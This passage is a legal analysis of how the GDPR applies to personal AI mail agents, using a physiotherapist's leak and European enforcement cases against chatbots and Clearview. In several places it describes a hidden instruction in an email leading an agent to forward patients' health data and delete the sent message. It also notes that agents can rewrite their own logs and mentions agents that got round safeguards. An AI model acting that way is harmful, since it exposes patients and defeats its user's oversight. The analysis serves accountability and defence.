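Suppose Anna had switched off the transcripts to save space and noticed nothing on Monday. Three weeks later, a patient calls about an email from a stranger who knows about his back operation and wants money. Anna investigates, finds the forwarded message in her sent folder, and only then becomes aware of the breach. The 72 hours begin three weeks after the leak, and until then the patients have had no warning. If the hidden instruction also included deleting the sent message, she may never establish what happened.

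Taken alone, Article 33 therefore gives a controller a reason not to look for breaches. But the EDPB considers the ability to detect a breach in good time an essential part of the security that Article 32 requires. A missing log can thus delay the duty to notify and also infringe Article 32. An authority can penalise poor security and a failure to notify separately.

How closely someone has to watch an agent depends on the risk. A self-employed physiotherapist would not usually be negligent for leaving logs unread over a weekend. But her agent could send patients' data at any hour without approval, and she could easily have set up an automatic alert for every message to a new address. The AP might accept a weekend's delay, but it would be much less likely to accept a delay of three weeks.

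The logs also have to outlast the interval between checks. Deleting transcripts after seven days limits what a thief can copy, but it destroys the evidence if Anna checks only once a fortnight. She could keep the full transcripts for a week and a bare list of recipients and times for longer. That list should be stored where the agent cannot change it, because agents with broad permissions can rewrite their own files.

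### When the mailbox is private

In version A, the conversation names 12 friends and relatives. If the household exemption applies, Anna does not have to notify the AP, tell her friends or keep a register, and the AP cannot order her to do so. She may tell them out of decency, but if she is embarrassed or never reads the log, they may not learn of the leak until someone misuses what they wrote.

The model provider does not fill this gap, although the GDPR still applies to it. A message sent from Anna's computer is not a breach of the provider's systems. Even if someone broke into those systems, the friends might hear nothing. If the provider is a processor, it must inform its customer, but an exempt customer has no duty to pass the warning on. If the provider keeps the prompts for its own purposes, it is a controller and must tell the data subjects itself if the risk is high. It would seldom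 have their addresses, so it would probably have to make a public announcement, which few of them would connect with their emails to Anna.

### Compensation under Article 82

A claimant has to show an infringement of the GDPR, material or non-material damage, and a causal link between them. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that an infringement alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

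Most victims of a leak cannot point to a financial loss. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the case about the hacked Bulgarian tax agency, a woman claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. In July 2019, the media had reported that outsiders had broken into the agency's systems and that personal data had appeared on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued.

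The CJEU held that fear of future misuse can in itself be non-material damage, provided the national court finds the fear well founded in the circumstances. It also held that a controller does not escape liability merely because a criminal caused the leak. To avoid liability, the controller must prove that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

Anna's patients would have a strong claim. A stranger went to some trouble to obtain their health details, so their fear is reasonable. Anna can't simply blame him, because her default installation let the agent send the conversation without her approval. If each of the 40 patients received what the Bulgarian woman asked for, Anna would owe about €20,000. This figure is only an illustration, since national courts set the amounts, and Article 82 compensates people without punishing the controller.

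Claims over an agent's own mistakes are less certain. In a 2024 case, an electronics shop had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour. The CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage if nobody has read the data. But in a 2025 case, where a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to someone else, the court accepted that fear or annoyance can count as damage. The claimant must prove both the feeling and its link to the infringement. A patient whose details an agent emailed to a neighbour could rely on the 2025 ruling.

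### Notified breaches in the Netherlands

The AP received 39,407 breach notifications in 2025, 4% more than the 37,839 it received in 2024, according to NL Times' *AI increases the dangers of phishing and cyberattacks, says Dutch data authority* (2026). The 2024 total was nearly 50% higher than the year before. Part of the growth may reflect better reporting. In 2024 the AP began letting organisations report several breaches at once, such as letters sent to wrong addresses, and it says they have reported more since.

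Notifications of account takeovers rose much faster, from 607 to 1,742. In these cases a criminal gains control of an account, often through a phishing email. The figures do not show how many breaches involved AI agents. A leak like Anna's might not look like a takeover to a mail service that checks for suspicious logins, because the message leaves through a program she has authorised and no unfamiliar device logs in.

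The harm can go beyond misuse of the data. Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports the AP's finding that a leak from the Dutch cervical cancer screening programme made people doubt whether to take part again. Anna's patients might similarly stop telling her what she needs to know to treat them.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes two separate proposals. The one amending the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the one amending the GDPR is still going through the legislative process.

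The Commission wants controllers to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling data subjects. It would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and have controllers report through a single EU portal.

In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline for breach notification, although they objected strongly to other parts of the package. Their press release, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), says the changes would greatly reduce the administrative burden without affecting the protection of personal data.

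The Council's position of 21 October 2026 includes the 96-hour notification deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). A June draft of that position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also includes the high-risk threshold and keeps the duty to document every breach. The draft would have the EDPB publish lists of circumstances in which a high risk is likely or unlikely. White reported for the privacy association IAPP that the Council prefers national reporting portals to a single European one.

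The June draft would also relieve small businesses with simple customer relationships, such as craftsmen, of some duties to inform people. But the relief would not apply if the business passes the data to other recipients, so a plumber whose agent sends customers' emails to a model provider would probably not benefit. The draft limits the proposed exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems by excluding data that someone gives the system while using it, such as a patient's email that an agent reads.

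The institutions can begin negotiating only when the European Parliament has its own position, which it did not yet have in late October. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) still referred to a proposal on 26 November. The heads of government had asked for agreement by the end of 2026. Until a new law applies, a controller must still notify the authority within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely.

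#### The same weekend under the proposed rule

| Likely result of the breach | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk unlikely | Record it | Record it |
| Some risk, but not high | Record it and notify the authority within 72 hours | Record it |
| High risk | Record it, notify the authority within 72 hours and tell the people affected without undue delay | The same, but with 96 hours to notify the authority |

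In version B, the leak creates a high risk, so Anna would still have to notify the AP. Her deadline would move from Thursday to Friday at 09:00, but she would have to tell her patients as quickly as now. The extra day would not help her much. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the longer deadline to make very little difference to most companies, because first notifications contain little detail.

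The threshold matters more. Suppose a plumber's agent sends one customer the list of next week's jobs, with 20 names, addresses and telephone numbers. A burglar could use the list, so there is some risk, but probably not a high one. The plumber currently has to notify the AP, but under the proposal he would only have to note the breach in his own records.

The EDPB and EDPS have a reasonable case for this change, since an authority that receives more than 100 notifications a day cannot look closely at most of them. But their claim that it would not affect protection is doubtful for self-hosted agents. If a faulty update made the same agent send job lists to the wrong customers at hundreds of small businesses, no single business could see the pattern. The AP could spot it today from the businesses' notifications, but under the proposed rule the evidence would be scattered across hundreds of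 private registers that the AP would have to know to ask for.

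## What enforcement against AI services and private individuals shows

No European data protection authority appears to have published a decision, fine or ban over a personal AI agent by 6 December 2026. Two news searches that day found none. Authorities don't publish every reprimand, and small fines seldom make the news, so a minor case may have gone unreported.

The closest case comes from Spain. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the AEPD received its first notification of a breach carried out with an AI agent. An attacker's agent logged in to an organisation's application, searched it for flaws and found one that let it access invoices and change personal data. The organisation itself notified the AEPD, which had yet to analyse its account. Anna's case differs because her agent leaked mail it was allowed to read, whereas the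 attacker used the agent to break in.

More cases may follow. Woollacott reports that the Irish DPC expects to deal with agents more often. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the EU may also investigate the two companies over agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other companies. Those investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. That ceiling is set by the AI Act for makers of general-purpose models, not by the GDPR.

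For now, the nearest precedents concern chatbots, a search engine for faces, and private people who misused cameras or email.

### Italy's orders against three chatbots

The Italian authority, the Garante, has acted against AI services more readily than its counterparts have. In each of these three cases it began with an urgent order to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

#### ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It suspended the ban, with conditions, on 11 April after OpenAI offered to cooperate. Within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts.

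The fine of €15 million came much later, on 2 November 2024. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court in Rome that heard OpenAI's appeal, lists the infringements the Garante had found:

- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 breach (Article 33).
- It had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it started (Articles 5(2) and 6).
- Its privacy policy did not inform people properly (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13).
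- It had no system for checking users' ages (Articles 24 and 25(1)).
- It had not run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023 (Article 83(5)(e)).

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. According to ThePrint, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. The Garante said it had already taken the company's cooperation into account.

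The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It found that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, so it did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court held that the DPC was the lead authority from then on, and that the Garante should have handed over the case.

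The Garante had sent Ireland only the infringements it considered ongoing and kept those that had ended. The court found no legal basis for that distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which competence can move to another authority until the first one adopts a final decision. It also objected that the Garante's approach would make competence depend on how long an infringement had lasted, which a court can establish only by examining the merits.

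*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, points out that the court never explained how the DPC could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If the DPC lacks that power, no authority can fine OpenAI for the launch. This objection is serious because the court's reasoning bars the Garante from acting without establishing which authority can act instead. A company could launch an agent from outside the EU, wait for complaints, and open an office in a member state before any authority reaches a decision. In March 2026 the Garante had not yet said whether it would appeal.

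The court did not examine the Garante's findings on legal basis, transparency and breach notification. The duties behind those findings apply equally to a company that runs agents as a service, but if the company's main EU establishment is in Ireland, the DPC would normally have to enforce them.

The AP is clearly competent to supervise Anna's physiotherapy practice, because she works only in the Netherlands. But it would first have to find out about her agent, and an order to her would stop only that agent.

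#### Replika

Replika is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Like a personal agent, it collects intimate details over a long period, but it does not open its user's mailbox or act through their accounts.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the chatbot Replika in Italy on 2 February 2023, mainly to protect children, and its American maker, Luka, promptly cut off Italian users. In June the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka made certain changes. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) nevertheless found that, when the block was imposed, Luka was breaching the rules on lawfulness and transparency (Articles 5(1)(a), 6, 12 and 13) and on data minimisation and data protection by design (Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1)). Luka said it excluded minors but asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender.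 The Garante fined Luka €5 million and gave it 30 days to correct its privacy policy and age checks. Luka has appealed.

The appeal may depend on the same point as OpenAI's. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, while the EDPB's *AI*, a summary of the decision, classes the case as national. If an Italian court accepted Luka's claim and followed the Rome judgment, it could annul this fine too.

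Luka also argued that users who volunteer sensitive information in a chat thereby explicitly consent to its use. That is doubtful even for those users, since Article 9 requires consent to a specified purpose. The argument could never work for a mail agent, because the friend's brother did not volunteer the news of his stroke to any software.

The Garante tested Replika by using it, and found in 2025 that a person rejected by the age check could still register by opening a private browser window and entering a different email address, even an invented one. Because Luka runs the service, the flaw was the same for everyone who signed up. In contrast, testing one copy of OpenClaw shows its defaults, but not which mailbox a particular user has connected or whether that user requires approval for outgoing messages.

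#### DeepSeek

The Garante took two days to issue its order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It sent the chatbot's two operating companies questions on 28 January 2025. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

On 30 January the Garante rejected this in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), because people in Italy were using the service. It found that the companies had breached the rules on legal basis (Article 6), information (Articles 12 to 14), the appointment of an EU representative (Article 27), cooperation with the authority (Article 31) and security (Article 32), and had violated data subjects' rights. It ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It imposed no fine but left its inquiry open.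 The website still worked that day for people who had already registered.

The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as continuing in March 2026. *Establish, Then Escape?* reports that about a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel because it has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority.

An agent can also use DeepSeek as its model provider. The order covers the data of anyone in Italy, so as worded it applies even when someone else's agent sends DeepSeek an email containing that data. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and a user can run one at home or rent access to it from another company. The order does not cover those copies, because it restricts processing only by the two companies it names. An order against a company that offered OpenClaw as a hosted service would have the same limit.

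### Clearview AI and the trouble of collecting

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture of someone and receive matching photographs with links to where they appeared. Five European authorities have fined it.

| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
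| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and another €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order that came with it |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if the infringements continued |

The authorities found that Clearview had no legal ground for building the database (Article 6). The French and Dutch authorities also found that it did not properly answer people who asked to see their data (Articles 12 and 15). The Dutch AP further found that Clearview had processed biometric data in breach of Article 9, had not told people about the processing (Article 14) and had no EU representative (Article 27).

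The fines against Clearview are hard to collect. The company has no office or known assets in the EU, and it maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. European authorities have no power to seize assets in New York, and American courts do not automatically enforce a foreign regulator's fine. France added a penalty to reinforce its original fine, but the penalty met the same obstacle. Clearview can no longer appeal the Dutch decision because it did not object in time, but losing that right did not make it pay.

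In September 2024, the AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the authority was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Dutch administrative law allows a fine on a person who in practice directed a company's infringement. In Wolfsen's view, this covers directors who know of the infringement, have the power to stop it and fail to do so. Directors travel and may own property in Europe, so a personal fine could be easier to collect than one on the company. The AP does not appear to have fined any of Clearview's directors.

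The same idea could put pressure on the directors of a foreign company that sells agents, if the company itself breaks the law. It would be harder to apply to the directors of the OpenClaw Foundation, because the Foundation would first have to break the law itself.

#### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Clearview challenged its British fine, and the case has gone on for more than four years. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains the first ruling, from October 2023. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that the law could apply to a company abroad that was involved in monitoring people's behaviour in the United Kingdom. However, Clearview by then served only foreign police and security bodies, so the tribunal considered its activities outside the kinds of processing the law covers.

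The ICO appealed and won on three of four grounds, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that the law did apply and that the ICO had been entitled to act. It sent the question of whether the fine should stand back to the lower tribunal, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) notes. On 19 December 2025, Clearview received permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

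The dispute matters to people who write to friends abroad. Suppose a woman in Leeds writes to a friend in New York, whose agent runs on an American company's servers and keeps notes on everyone who writes to him. Because the company offers its service to the friend and not to her, she would probably have to show that it was monitoring her behaviour for the UK GDPR to apply to it. Her case would be weaker than the one against Clearview, because Clearview's customers search for a particular person, while the agent only records what it receives. It would be stronger if the company itself used the notes to build a profile of her. The EU's GDPR contains the same test, but a British ruling does not bind courts in the EU.

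### Fines on private individuals

For enforcement purposes, someone who runs an agent at home is more like a homeowner whose security camera films beyond their property than like OpenAI. Data protection authorities do fine private individuals who fall outside the household exemption, but the fines are usually modest.

In 2018 the Austrian authority fined a man €2,200 over cameras at his home in an apartment complex. They filmed the residents' shared parking spaces, paths, courtyard and gardens, as well as part of a neighbouring property. He had no legal ground for filming so much (Articles 5 and 6 GDPR), and he had not put up proper notices (Article 13). The situation was like that in *Ryneš*, but the GDPR now applied.

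In early 2019 the data protection authority of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt fined a man €2,500 for disclosing email addresses without a legal ground under Article 6. He had repeatedly emailed politicians, journalists and businesses with all their addresses visible, so each recipient could see those of between 131 and 153 others.

In a much more serious Austrian case, also from 2019, a football coach was fined €11,000 for secretly filming players in the shower for years.

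The €20 million ceiling also applies to individuals, but under recital 150, authorities should consider the person's economic situation and the general level of income in the country. Under recital 148, an authority may issue a reprimand instead if a fine would disproportionately burden the person.

The German case is the closest to what a mail agent might do. An agent that emails a change of address to all its user's contacts, with every recipient's address visible, discloses the same kind of data in the same way. It could do so in seconds, without the user seeing the message. A user who sent such an announcement to friends would have a good claim to the household exemption, whereas the sender in the German case wrote to people in public and professional roles about matters that were not purely private. A self-employed user writing to customers would have no claim to the exemption.

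These cases are a poor guide to how an authority would learn about an agent. The Austrian's neighbours could see his cameras, and the recipients of the German's emails could see the evidence in the emails themselves. Anna's patients cannot see that her agent has stored a note about them, so a complaint is likely only after something has visibly gone wrong, such as an email to the wrong person. The fined individuals had also each acted themselves, which made it easy to establish fault.

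### Does a user have to be at fault?

In December 2023, the CJEU settled a dispute over whether an authority could fine a controller that had broken the GDPR through no fault of its own (*Deutsche Wohnen*, C-807/21).

Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, kept tenants' data, including pay slips, tax records and bank statements, in an archive from which it could not delete records it no longer needed. The Berlin authority objected in 2017, found on a second inspection in 2019 that too little had changed, and fined the company about €14.5 million. A Berlin court ended the case because German law required the authority to show that a particular manager had committed the offence. The prosecutor appealed, and the next court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR allowed this requirement and whether a fine required fault.

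The CJEU held that an authority may fine a company without first attributing the infringement to an identified person. A company is liable for infringements by anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management took no part and did not know. However, the authority may impose a fine only if the controller acted intentionally or negligently. This condition is met if the controller could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know that it was breaking the GDPR.

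A court has already annulled one fine over this requirement. In 2021 the Luxembourg regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising. An appeal court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026 because the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon had been negligent, although the court confirmed that Amazon had lacked a valid legal basis and had not informed people properly. The CNPD (2026) noted that Amazon had by then complied with the regulator's order to change its practices. An authority can therefore order a controller to stop without showing fault, but it must examine fault before it imposes a fine.

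#### Installing an agent after a public warning

Suppose Anna installed her agent with its default settings in March 2026, a month after the AP advised against using OpenClaw on systems with confidential data. The agent then leaked the health details of 40 patients.

Never having heard of the warning would not help her much, because the test is what she could not have been unaware of, and a health professional who connects new software to patients' messages can be expected to look up its risks. A brief search would have turned up the warning. She would have a better argument that the AP had warned about security in general and had never told her that her own set-up was illegal. But the duty to secure health data is well known, and the AP had named the two features that made her installation dangerous, full access and the lack of human approval. A finding of negligence is very likely for the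 default installation.

If she had installed it in January, before the warning, the AP would have to rely on other evidence. Researchers had already published some of the flaws, but mostly in places a physiotherapist would not read. She would still have known that she was letting a program send patients' messages without asking her. That alone might be enough, though a smaller fine or a reprimand would be more likely. A user who installed the agent in January and left it running unchanged through the spring would be in nearly the same position as one who installed it in March, because Article 32 applies as long as the processing lasts.

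Anna would be in a stronger position with the limited agent from her impact assessment, which reads only the appointments address and cannot send anything. If a new kind of attack extracted a few messages, the AP could point out that it had advised against any such use. But it would be hard to call Anna negligent, because the warning was general advice and she had considered the risk in writing and removed the features that caused it. If she had identified a serious risk in the assessment and then ignored it, the assessment would count against her, because it would prove that she knew of the risk.

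The ruling on companies is harder to apply to agents. If a receptionist connects an agent to a clinic's mailbox to get through the mail faster, an authority can fine the clinic even if its directors didn't know, because the receptionist was acting on its behalf. But the law cannot attribute an agent's carelessness to anyone, because the agent is not a person. If the agent writes to a patient's employer about an unpaid bill, the authority has to find fault in something a human did or failed to do, such as allowing the agent to send messages without approval. If the user had set up a technical block on such messages and it failed because of an unforeseeable defect, there might be an infringement without fault. The AP could then order her to stop using the agent but could not fine her.

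### A company to order and a service to switch off

The Italian orders worked quickest where a company controlled the service and wanted to keep its users. OpenAI and Luka changed their products within months of losing access to Italy, long before either was fined. A court has since annulled one fine and the other is under appeal, but the changes did not depend on them. The commitments the DPC obtained over private messages depended on the same interest in the European market. Clearview had no European business to lose and ignored the orders against it.

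Large fines also require a company that the regulator can reach. The AP fined Uber almost €825 million for unlawful automated decisions and for telling people too little about profiling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The AP could only offer public advice about OpenClaw.

The AP could not stop OpenClaw the way the Garante stopped ChatGPT, because the volunteers who write OpenClaw do not run it for anyone. Even if the Foundation took down the download page, the copies already on people's computers would keep working. The AP would have to act against individual users instead. If 10,000 of the three million users the project claimed in April lived in the Netherlands, and the AP dealt with ten every working day, it would need about four years once it had found them.

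Some of the services around the agent have an operator. Moltbook closed its open database within hours after a security company contacted it. An authority could order a model provider to change what it does with prompts, or a company that rents out ready-made agents to change their defaults. Such orders could protect many correspondents at once, but they would not affect the transcripts on a user's computer or the messages an agent sends from it.

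## Whether the law can oversee an agent that chooses its own steps

Fines and orders come after something has gone wrong, but the GDPR also has rules that should work earlier, by limiting what a controller may do with personal data. Its drafters had in mind clerks and conventional programs, which mostly follow steps set out for them, whereas an agent chooses many of its own steps. The British regulator, the ICO, examined the consequences of this difference in January 2026, shortly before the Dutch AP and the Spanish AEPD published their own views on agents.

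### The British *Tech Futures* report

In its report, the ICO looked two to five years ahead and described four ways organisations might adopt agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO did not intend the report as "guidance" or "formal regulatory expectations". Ignoring it therefore does not in itself break the law. But the report does show how the ICO interprets the UK GDPR, whose basic principles match those of the EU GDPR.

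The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, the report's main chapter on the law, rejects the idea that agents are legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control how an agent behaves, but it holds organisations responsible because they still decide whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to tolerate.

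The ICO expects that some organisations will define their purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do. It wants a specific purpose for each stage of processing and objects to giving an agent access to data just because they might be useful later. The people it consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see, and some suggested widening its access as it proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start, because an agent with more information about its user gives better results.

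Personal assistants raise a further problem because they combine data that used to be kept in separate services. Such an agent may need the user's messages, calendar, accounts and possibly proof of identity, and information about the people the user deals with. The ICO warns that combining this data can undermine security and encryption and increase the risk of surveillance and breaches. It attributes the problem to business models and product design more than to the technology.

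The ICO expected most people to get their agents from outside providers. It thought members of the public were unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent themselves, so it wanted suppliers to make sure a system suits their customers before selling it. OpenClaw, which spread in the same month, has no supplier to do this.

The report also lists unclear controller and processor roles as a new risk. The ICO considers it essential to identify at least one controller, but it does not work through concrete cases as the AEPD did a month later.

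### From principles to evidence

The ICO has since become more specific. According to NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks*, it consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026. On 8 October it announced that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) lists Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI among them, and adds that the ICO had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

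On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document with six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. Under each theme, the ICO sets out what it expects and what it still wants to find out. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account in enforcement. The ICO had not yet published the code or the related guidance when it released its report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on 13 November.

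Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the ICO asked about keeping sessions separate, about logs that reveal tampering and about identifying individual agents. These questions concern how an organisation could prove what its agent did. The ICO is still collecting evidence on that, but it has no doubt that organisations are responsible for their agents.

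### Is "manage my mail" a specific purpose?

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Other rules depend on this one, because without a definite purpose nobody can say which data are necessary or how long the controller may keep them.

In a 2013 opinion on the earlier directive, the EU's data protection authorities listed "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" among the purposes that are usually too vague. "Manage my mail" is also too vague, because it doesn't specify a goal. Anna's agent could cite it to justify answering a patient, compiling a list of patients who complain, or writing to a patient's employer about an unpaid invoice. "Answer requests to make, move or cancel appointments" is specific, because an outsider could check whether a given step served it.

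Under data protection law, the controller sets the purposes for using personal data and need not repeat them in every instruction. Anna may therefore type "manage my mail" if she has recorded her separate purposes elsewhere. Employers have always told secretaries to deal with the mail, and nobody considers that unlawful. A secretary at a practice works within its specific purposes, such as treatment, appointments and billing.

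But a secretary also knows, without being told, not to mention a patient's treatment to the patient's employer. Anna cannot count on an agent to know this every time, so she has to turn each purpose in her records into limits on what the agent can open and do. Otherwise, those purposes have little effect on the agent.

#### New uses of old data

Purpose limitation also covers later uses, which must be compatible with the original purpose unless the data subject has consented or a law provides for the new use. Under Article 6(4), the controller must consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and any safeguards.

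Suppose a patient asks to move an appointment because she has lost her job. The agent needs the request, and perhaps the reason, to reply, but it also saves the reason in its memory. A month later it finds the note and asks her to pay in advance, which it doesn't ask of anyone else. She mentioned her job to explain the change of time, and using that information to judge whether she can pay is very probably incompatible with that purpose.

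A human controller is supposed to notice when the purpose changes and consider whether the new use is compatible with the original one. But an agent moves from one use to the next within a single task, and nothing in the software marks the point where the purpose changed. The ICO warns that agents may reuse information in this way, or look for new information without the person concerned knowing. Anna can apply the compatibility test in advance to types of reuse, for example by deciding that the agent may not use anything from appointment messages for billing. The agent then needs separate memories for the two activities, because the test doesn't help if Anna learns of a new use only when a patient complains.

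### When does an agent make a decision about someone?

The message about advance payment may also fall under Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The controller may rely on such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the data subject, if a law authorises it, or if the data subject has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, people can give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on special category data, which generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

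#### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the CJEU decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her, and she asked SCHUFA for access to her data. It told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

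The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, argued that it had decided nothing. Had the CJEU agreed, the loan applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. This matters for people who write to an agent's user, because they seldom know there is anything to object to.

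#### Which actions qualify

Article 22 covers only some of what a mail agent does. The table gives probable answers for Anna's practice, assuming she approves nothing beforehand.

| What the agent does | Does Article 22 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moves an appointment by a day | No | The effect on the patient is small. |
| Marks a message as not urgent, so that treatment starts weeks later | Probably | EU regulators count access to health services among the significant effects. |
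| Refuses a new patient because of old messages about unpaid bills | Very probably | It assesses a person and denies that person care. |
| Rejects an applicant for a job at the practice | Yes | Recital 71 gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. |
| Writes to a patient's employer about an invoice | Uncertain | The effect may be serious, but the email is hardly a decision about the patient. |
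| Forwards patients' messages because of a hidden instruction | Probably not | The agent discloses data without assessing or deciding anything about the patients. |

Article 22 deals with decisions about people, so it largely doesn't cover the most damaging things a mail agent is likely to do, such as leaking information or sending messages to the wrong person.

Where the article does apply, Anna cannot avoid it by clicking "approve". If the agent labels some patients as unlikely to pay and she turns all of them away, she draws strongly on the label. *SCHUFA* concerned two separate organisations, so a court would have to extend it to a single practice. EU regulators' guidelines on automated decisions lead to the same result more simply, because they require human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and routine approval does not meet that standard.

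Anna would also have to explain the decision. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An agent will readily produce an explanation if she asks for one, but Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with how it reached the result. Anna could therefore give the patient a plausible but false explanation without knowing it.

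#### The looser British rule

Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* notes that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed certain restrictions on automated decisions. The Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with a rule that generally permits such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds, including legitimate interests. The controller must tell people about significant decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions largely still apply to significant decisions based on special category data.

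A physiotherapist in Leeds would therefore gain little, because her agent would usually be working with health data. A landlord there would gain more, since he could rely on legitimate interests to let an agent reject applicants for a flat. A landlord in Utrecht would need explicit consent or would have to show that the automated decision was necessary for a contract.

The British safeguards mostly help after the decision, and by then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else. The ICO gives a similar example of a lettings company whose agent judges a tenant's reliability from wrong information. If the agent has drawn on many sources and made its own inferences, the company may not be able to find the original error, let alone correct everything that followed from it.

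### Data protection by design

Article 25 comes closest to regulating how an agent works. It requires the controller to build the data protection principles into its processing, when it chooses the means and during the processing itself. By default, the controller may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with it, how long it keeps it and who can see it.

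An agent that can read a whole mailbox, take notes automatically and send mail is close to the opposite of that default. If Anna installs it in her practice without changing its settings, she breaches Article 25. To comply, she has to find and reverse decisions that other people made in code she has never read. The article binds only controllers, so those people do not breach it. Recital 78 merely encourages them to take data protection into account.

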